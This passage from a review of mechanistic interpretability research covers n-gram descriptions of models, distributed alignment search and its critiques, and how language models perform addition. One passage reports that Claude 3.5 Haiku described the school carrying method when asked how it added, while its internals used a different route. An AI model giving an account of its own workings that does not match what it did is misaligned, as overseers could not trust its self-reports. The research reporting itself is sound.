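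There are 378 such rules. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely next token. The table compares the results with those of a single rule that always uses the longest recent sequence found in the training data, up to seven tokens.

| Training text and model size | Best rule for each prediction | Single fixed rule |
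|---|---|---|
| Simple children's stories, 160 million parameters | 79% | 57% |
| Wikipedia, 1.4 billion parameters | 68% | 44% |

The rules can also reproduce the model's mistakes. In one story, both the model and the best rule predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word was "climb".

The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. With enough rules, this would always succeed: a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting that token, would agree with the model every time. Nguyen's rules do better than that, because their full probabilities also get closer to the model's as the rules use more tokens. But a program would have to choose the rule from the text alone, and Nguyen has no method for this beyond the fixed rule. Nguyen therefore calls the results descriptions rather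 than explanations.

The rules are also short only if we don't count the n-gram tables they use. Each table can have almost as many rows as the children's stories have tokens, which is 480 million, while the model has 160 million parameters.

Agreement hardly changed with model size. On Wikipedia, with a slightly different way of choosing the best rule, it was 64 percent for a model with 160 million parameters and 65 percent for one with 1.4 billion. That is mildly encouraging for scaling, but these are small models trained on fairly uniform text. Nguyen thinks the best language models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics. The rules also use only the last few tokens and statistics from the training data, so they can't do induction over long distances, such as copying a new name that appeared 100 tokens ago.

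Nguyen found a way to predict which parts of a model's behaviour the rules will describe well. When models trained on the same data in different orders agree on a prediction, an n-gram rule usually comes close to it, even if the preceding text is rare. Predictions that vary from one training run to the next may be partly noise, and there would be little reason to make a program reproduce them.

Later work connects these statistics to models' internal components. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models' predictions correlate strongly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training, and that some neurons are apparently dedicated to particular n-grams, with more of them in larger models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies parameters that are necessary and sufficient for bigram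 predictions, which depend only on the current token.

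## Matching a program's variables to the activations of large models

Redwood Research could test the induction program because its researchers already knew which attention heads to examine. For most behaviours of a large model, nobody knows in advance where the model stores a program's variable, and a correct hypothesis will fail its test if the researcher swaps the wrong neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns where the variable is.

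### Learning a rotation

Their smallest example is a network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons. The first holds 0.94p − 0.34q and the second holds 0.34p + 0.94q. The network adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and answers True if the result is above zero. It is right on all four input pairs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron holds p. In the base input, p is 0 and q is 1. In the source input, both are 1. Taking p from the source should make the answer True. But when the researcher replaces the first neuron's base value, −0.34, with its source value, 0.60, the total comes to −0.26 and the network still answers False.

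The guess fails because the network stores p and q along directions tilted 20 degrees from the neuron axes, though it keeps the two perfectly separate. Rotating the pair of neuron values by 20 degrees to undo the tilt gives two coordinates that equal p and q. The researcher can rotate the activations for both inputs this way, swap the first coordinate, and reverse the rotation. The total is then 0.08, and the network outputs True.

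In a language model, the activation vector has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates for the variable to occupy. The researcher then runs the model on many pairs of inputs, swaps those coordinates between the two runs, and compares the model's output with the program's output when its variable is swapped. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the two outputs closer, while the model's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

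The program has to exist before the search starts, because it supplies the correct answer for each swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers typically have to specify the whole program first. So the method can test a hypothesis, but researchers have to come up with it themselves.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues scored 100 percent on a small network trained on a version of the task with two pairs of shapes. They also scored 100 percent on a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, using sentences that differed in a single word. The variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the location they had found into two parts, one for each word, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. No such split worked for the shapes. A location can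 therefore score perfectly just because it holds enough information to work out the variable, even if the model doesn't store the variable itself there.

### Four programs with the same outputs

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is weak by current standards, but the study is a good example of how to choose between rival programs. Each prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time.

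Wu and colleagues wrote four programs that each solve the task perfectly. They extended the search to learn how many coordinates each variable needed. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy they found for each program and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Program | Variables tested | Highest score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
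| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Interval | The range as a single item | 72% | 60% |

The programs always give the same answers, so only swaps can tell them apart. Suppose the base input has a range of 2 to 6 dollars and an amount of 7, so the answer is no. The source input has a range of 5 to 9 dollars and an amount of 6. If the model stores the midpoint, the swap moves the middle of the base range from 4 to 7. The range still extends 2 dollars in each direction, so it now includes the amount and the answer should change to yes. If the model instead stores whether the amount is above the lower bound, the swap should change nothing, because the amount is above the lower bound in both inputs.

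The two programs that check bounds scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Much higher scores were unlikely, because Alpaca makes mistakes that the programs don't. The scores were high just after the amount, dropped over the next few tokens, and rose again at the last token of the prompt. This suggests that Alpaca makes the comparisons early and copies the results to the last token, where it has to answer.

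The results also held when the inputs changed. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with one price range and tested it on another, where it scored 95 percent. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", left the score for both bounds at 83 percent. When they ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights, the best score was 69 percent, hardly better than the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero when the inputs changed.

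The low scores of the other two programs are weaker evidence. A rotation can miss a variable that the model stores in a more complicated way, and a midpoint can take many values, whereas each comparison has only two. The search also covered only the prompt from the amount onwards. Alpaca could have computed a midpoint as soon as the range appeared and retrieved it when needed.

The successful program is very short.

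```
def answer(amount, low, high):
    above = amount > low
    below = amount < high
    return above and below
```

The study is good evidence that Alpaca has something like the intermediate variables `above` and `below`. It does not explain how Alpaca reads "8.55" as a number or how it carries out the comparison. A complete program for the behaviour would have to include these steps, which are probably most of the computation. The program also can't explain Alpaca's mistakes. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the results of swaps still matched the program 71 percent of the time, so Alpaca may compute the same variables there and narrowly miss the right answer.

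### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers still use distributed alignment search. In 2026, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applied it to pronouns, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* to grammar, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* to arithmetic.

A harder test of a variable is whether it helps predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Olah considers such prediction a main purpose of interpretability. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer new questions correctly, mostly using variables that earlier researchers had proposed and tested.

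For example, a researcher who has studied the price task in dollars might want to know whether the model will also get it right in lira. The researcher runs the lira prompt and copies the part of the activations that should hold one of the program's variables into the model's runs on several dollar prompts that it answers correctly. If the model computed the variable properly for the lira prompt, its answers to the dollar prompts should change as the program predicts. The more often they do, the more likely the model's answer about lira is to be right.

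Huang, Tao and colleagues measured how often a swapping method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. When they changed the currency, the method scored 86 percent. The model's own confidence and a classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt each scored at most 63 percent. The swapping method did best on eight of ten tests with altered inputs, and its average score was about 14 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

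The method did less well where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, it scored 79 percent, against 81 percent for the model's confidence. Some variables also passed their swap tests but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Still, a variable that was only an artifact of the search would be unlikely to predict mistakes in another currency, so these results make the variables in the price task more credible.

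### Finding the inputs that a program covers

An interchange intervention accuracy of 78 percent is hard to interpret because the program might be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for telling these cases apart.

They test every pair of inputs in a sample and link the two if swapping the variable between them works in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked. Finally, they check that the groups are not an accident of the sample by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

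They first tried this on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are comparisons between tokens. They started with a deliberately poor hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. The search found a location in the middle of the network that scored about 78 percent. In the largest group of inputs there, "a and b" was false. The answer on those inputs is c, so a location that stores only c looks as if it stores the answer.

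A calculation supports this. Suppose the location stores exactly c, and each comparison is true half the time, independently of the others. If c is true in the source, the swap gives the expected answer. If c is false, the swap gives the expected answer only when the two inputs agree on "a and b", which happens 62.5 percent of the time. The overall score should therefore be about 81 percent, close to the observed score.

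Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the program as a variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to "a". They recovered the full program, starting from only its output. They could also rule out "(a or c) and (b or c)", which always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. This partly addresses the problem that someone has to think of the program first, although they had trained the network on a task with a known formula.

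The next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, without fine-tuning. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then looks up the answer there. Only 24 percent of pairs had links. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by examining each position by hand. A classifier that used the statement's position picked out a set of new inputs on which the hypothesis scored 90 percent. With a classifier that used the model's internal features, the score was 98 percent. A researcher can therefore predict on which inputs the hypothesis will describe the model's behaviour well.

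In the last test, which was about facts, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language of a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The best location scored only 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. The second figure is weak evidence that the location holds language, because swapping the language of London for that of Sydney should leave the answer unchanged, and a location that held nothing about language would also pass. As Li and colleagues conclude, the location does not represent language in general.

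This shows that narrowing a hypothesis to the inputs where it works makes the test too easy unless the variable still takes different values across those inputs. Li and colleagues also note that they mostly studied programs with one variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large group of inputs passes.

### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

The most serious objection to distributed alignment search is that it may create the variable it appears to find. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen.

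Suppose an activation vector is (1, 0) when Mary comes first in the sentence and (−1, 0) when John does, but no later part of the model uses the first entry. The second entry is always 0 in normal use, but if it were 1, the model would answer as if Mary came first. The model therefore doesn't use this vector to keep track of the order of the names.

Now suppose the search rotates the vector by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate halfway between the two entries. Taking this coordinate from the Mary sentence changes the John sentence's vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the model answers as if Mary came first. The swap has used the first entry, which does not affect the model's answer, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

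Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes very little to the John and Mary task. They argue that MLP layers are especially prone to this because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons don't affect what the layer writes. They think the residual stream is a safer place to search, and they found a direction there for the order of the names that further experiments confirmed. The Alpaca study also searched the residual stream.

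Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the swap still has its effect. Wu and colleagues applied it to a toy network that copies its input through a single neuron. Makelov and colleagues had called this neuron a genuine case, but the test would class it as an illusion. Swapping the neuron's value from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, but after the removal the output only reaches 1.8.

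They also argue that the supposed illusion in GPT-2 small was weak. The swaps in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2 percent, although the model gets the task right 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the swaps shifted the model's preference between the two names, which can change a lot without changing the answer. The reply shows that the test is too strict and that this example would not have fooled a researcher who looked at accuracy, but it does not rule out illusions with high accuracy.

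### Alignments flexible enough to fit any program

A rotation is a fairly restricted way to look for a variable. Some models seem to store information in ways that no rotation can separate, so researchers have reason to try more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the map, almost any program fits almost any network that solves the task.

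The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations still contain all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, some setting of the activations produces it. A sufficiently complicated map could then read the inputs from the activations, compute the program's answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the network would only have to output what the map had already computed.

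Using a flexible map between a program's variables and a model's activations, Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100 percent on the John and Mary task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Maps restricted to rotations came close to 100 percent only after the models were trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. The flexible maps also did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during the search for the map. Restricting the map and testing on new inputs therefore both help, but nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a map should be.

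The Alpaca study used rotations, tested them on new inputs, and compared the results with a randomly initialized model, so this objection does not seriously weaken its findings. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that maps even slightly more flexible than rotations can mislead. Its maps rotate the activations and then apply a further linear transformation to just two coordinates.

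They began with a rule that no competent model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1B, a small language model, they found a location where swapping the subject's gender appeared to control the verb. The map had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Unlike in the example with Mary and John, the model could be using both directions, but for different purposes.

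The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 into the tens column. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1 percent of such sums right. Earlier researchers could not find the carry with a rotation, but the more flexible map found a location that passed the swap test. Yet when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly depends on them. They acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the removal, and that the model might store the carry in some other way.

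They also prove that ordinary rotations can produce such false variables, though under stricter conditions. They suggest detecting them by moving the activations around in the two dimensions and recording how the output changes. For a real variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, inputs with different values already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs. For the false ones, the inputs differed along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one.

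### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even without such tricks, many different programs can match the same network, and a program can match more than one circuit.

A toy network adapted from the reply to Makelov and colleagues illustrates this. It has three copies of its input x and computes x − x + x. One explanation is that the first copy carries the signal and the other two cancel out. Another is that the third copy carries it and the first two cancel out. Suppose x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input. Replacing the first copy with its source value gives 5 − 1 + 1, and replacing the third gives 1 − 1 + 5. Both outputs are 5, as the explanations predict, so both explanations pass.

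In this case, the choice may not matter for predicting the output, but it would matter for monitoring or removing the signal. The Alpaca study also acknowledged that even a perfect score would identify a correct structure, but perhaps not the only one. Researchers can still distinguish rival programs that predict different results for some swap, as they did with the midpoint and the bounds, but they can only eliminate the rivals they think of.

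*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva (March 2026), tests whether two models work in the same way without choosing a program to describe how either one works. For each model, Sun and Toneva make variants by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If not, they conclude that the two models share an interpretation.

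To check this on known cases, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each program and compared them in pairs. Pairs with the same program got high similarity scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

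They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the John and Mary task. Average similarity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier research had also found the same circuit across Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. If this pattern holds more generally, researchers could work out a program on a small model and apply it to a larger one from the same family, which would make scaling much easier. However, the largest model had under 3 billion parameters, and the comparison relied on circuits that researchers had already found. It also used only 200 sentences about two people, so it doesn't show that the models would still work alike on prompts like those where the GPT-2 circuit failed.

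Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names parts of speech. The similarity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. A short grammatical program might therefore better describe how GPT-2 closes a bracket than how it chooses "the", but we can't tell from a similarity score what that program would be.

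## How language models add: a task for which a short program exists

When researchers fail to find a short program for some behaviour of a language model, they often can't tell whether no such program exists or the model doesn't use one. With addition, they can rule out the first possibility, because children learn a short program for it at school. Here it is for two numbers of equal length, with their digits listed from right to left.

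```
def add(a, b):
    carry, answer = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        total = x + y + carry
        answer.append(total % 10)
        carry = total // 10
    return answer + [carry]
```

To add 36 and 59, the program adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It needs only a table of one-digit sums, and it works for numbers of any length. A transformer with enough layers could add two columns this way.

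### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic

Researchers first worked out an addition mechanism in detail on a toy task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30 percent of all pairs of numbers as training data. The network first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

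To add a and b, the network places each number on a circle and adds their angles. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a rule from trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle is not precise enough because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak. If the 113 numbers sit in order around the circle, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

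This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A one-line formula therefore describes the whole model, which is the broadest scope a hypothesis written as a program can have.

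But similar networks can learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some added angles as above, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Networks with constant attention instead used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6, 11 + 3 and 12 + 2 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7.

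The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock, for example, 10 + 4 makes 2 and 11 + 5 makes 4, but both pairs have the same midpoint. The networks compensate by using several circles. One network got 33 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91 percent with three. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores, while the Clock formula explained only 75 percent. Pizza and Clock networks both place numbers on circles and give the right answers, so a researcher who had checked only those two things could easily have chosen the wrong program. Yip and colleagues were studying Pizza networks when they found MLP neurons approximating an integral.

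### Thousands of narrow rules

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with many other tasks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). It used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that each was a single token.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. For each operation, only about 200 neurons per layer in those MLPs mattered much, or 3,200 in total.

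Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a particular number leaves a certain remainder. Each raises the right answer's score slightly, and these increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish from both an algorithm and memorised sums.

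They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to such rules. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 percent with those the rule picks out, so the figure doesn't mean that the rules explain 91 percent of what the neurons do.

Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and did less damage on other prompts. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a prompt did much more damage, including in the 70-billion-parameter model. These ablations show that the neurons matter on the prompts where their rules apply, but not that the rules alone would produce the right answers, because the remaining neurons kept their real activations.

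The rules also seem to depend little on how the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared how three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, handle arithmetic written in symbols, words and code. The neurons mostly followed the same broad rules in all three forms, though less so for division.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. On every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent.

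They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line, which gives its size, and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36, 46 and 56 all fall at the same point. Adding two numbers' angles on a circle gives the remainder when their sum is divided by that circle's period.

| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
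|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

This method adds without carrying a 1. The last circle would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the smaller circles help separate 95 from 94 and 96.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the answer. To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt, then replaced the new number's activations with the helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original number's activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

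This is good evidence that the model uses these variables, but weaker evidence for the algorithm that connects them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric rule as the small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation. Modelling the inputs to the most important neurons as combinations of waves preserved about 75 percent of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a general statistical summary of the same size.

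### Working through 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that seem to lead from one prompt to one output. To make one, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features in place of neurons. Few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The active features become the points of the graph, and lines show how strongly each affects the others. The researchers then delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

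The substitute does not match the model exactly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It is therefore a hypothesis about a single prompt, which researchers can test by changing the features in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

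For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two paths. One combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Both paths contribute to the answer, 95. Written as a program, this looks roughly like:

```
def add(a, b):
    rough = rough_table[near(a), near(b)]    # about 92
    last  = digit_table[a % 10, b % 10]      # 5
    return closest_number(to=rough, ending_in=last)
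```

There are only three steps, and the first two look up an answer in a table. To estimate the size of these tables, suppose `near` rounds each number to the closest multiple of 5. Each number then changes by at most 2, so the rough sum is off by at most 4, and only one number that close to it has the right last digit. For numbers up to 99, the rough table needs 21 × 21 = 441 entries and the digit table needs 100, far fewer than the 10,000 in a table of every sum. But with three-digit numbers, the rough table would need over 40,000 entries, while the school program would need no new ones. Haiku's real ranges overlap and vary in width, so these numbers only illustrate how the tables grow.

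A model might need such tables because a neuron that adds up separate evidence from each of the two numbers, and responds if the total is high enough, can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two pairs contain the same four numbers and provide the same total evidence. The table entries provide the step in between.

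Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features in Haiku. Without the "ends in 6" feature, the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9, so the rough path still worked. But if the rough sum is 92, the function above would return 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is. Without the "ends in 9" feature, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6. The function correctly includes two paths, but it doesn't capture exactly how the model combines them.

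The model also uses the digit table outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 is active in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This part of the model works much like a function that a programmer writes once and calls from many places.

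Asking a model how it adds is not a reliable way to find its program. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1, but their graph for the original answer showed the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

### Adding months as if they were numbers

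At least two short programs can answer the question "What month is six months after August?" One moves six places around a circle of twelve months. The other turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second program, even though the model represents months in a circle, which suggests the first.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the month, the number of months to add and the result. They then copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying the result from a month question into an ordinary sum produced the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. A circle of twelve months can't explain this, because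 2 and 14 are the same point on it. Weekdays and hours gave similar results.

Most of the addition in one important layer depends on 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period.

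These neurons also suggest how the model might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The rule from trigonometry requires multiplication, and each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity comes from the starting point and the other from the number to add. But on ordinary sums, both quantities depend on both numbers, so the calculation is harder to follow.

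The two-step program helps explain the model's mistakes. In 63 percent of the month questions the model got wrong, copying its intermediate result into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total. For example, the model might compute that twenty months after October is month 30 but fail to convert 30 to June. The study covered only one model and did not explain how it does this conversion.

### Carries in longer sums

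To add longer numbers, a model needs to handle carries. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it also has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers.

They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the estimated carry into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This rounds down to 1, and adding it to the hundreds digits gives 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, the correct first digit of 651.

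This hypothesis also predicts where mistakes will occur. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 9, the pressure is 0.99 and there is no carry, but if they add up to 9 and 10, it is exactly 1 and there is a carry. A small error in the model's estimate can make the digit wrong by one. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes cluster near such thresholds. Their evidence comes mainly from reading the activations in the last layer, so it is stronger evidence that the model represents this quantity than of how the model calculates it.

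Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models from 2025, all became less accurate as numbers got longer. In most of their errors, the model either lined up the columns wrongly or got a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying when the digits added up to 9. These two kinds made up 88 percent of Claude's errors, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini's. The carry errors looked largely independent, so a sum with more borderline columns is more likely to go wrong.

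Small transformers can learn something closer to the school method if they train only on arithmetic. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a model of five-digit addition as adding each column, making a carry and using it in the next column. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication problems with a space before each digit of the answer. It suggests that large language models may lack an explicit carry because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, the program a model learns depends on its training data and number format as well as the task, and a result from a toy model may not transfer even when the task is the same.

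### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement isn't simply due to differences between models. Much of it seems to come from describing the same models at different levels. "The sum ends in 5" is a rule about one neuron, but it also describes a point on the circle with period 10. Similarly, a neuron that responds to even results responds to a point on the circle with period 2. The 28 neurons in Llama fit both descriptions, because each one responds to a simple pattern and together they add angles.

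*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests a similar way to combine heuristics with digits. In a small sample, neurons for results between 900 and 999 belonged to a group that produces the hundreds digit, and neurons for even results to a group that produces the last digit. The heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a single label for such an ability can hide several interacting mechanisms.

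But some of the disagreement is real. If a model simply added angles, the neurons for each circle should cover it evenly and respond whenever their rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons stay inactive on prompts where they should respond. Anthropic's researchers found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which a few circles can't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing quantities, where exact calculation and heuristics can coexist in one model. Circles probably account for most of how these models add small numbers, and irregular rules for much of the rest.

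### A program made of votes

A collection of heuristics can also be a program. Nikankin and colleagues' account of addition would look something like this.

```
def add(a, b):
    scores = [0] * 1001
    for applies, votes in rules:       # about 3,200 rules
        if applies(a, b):
            for number, vote in votes:
                scores[number] += vote
    return scores.index(max(scores))
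```

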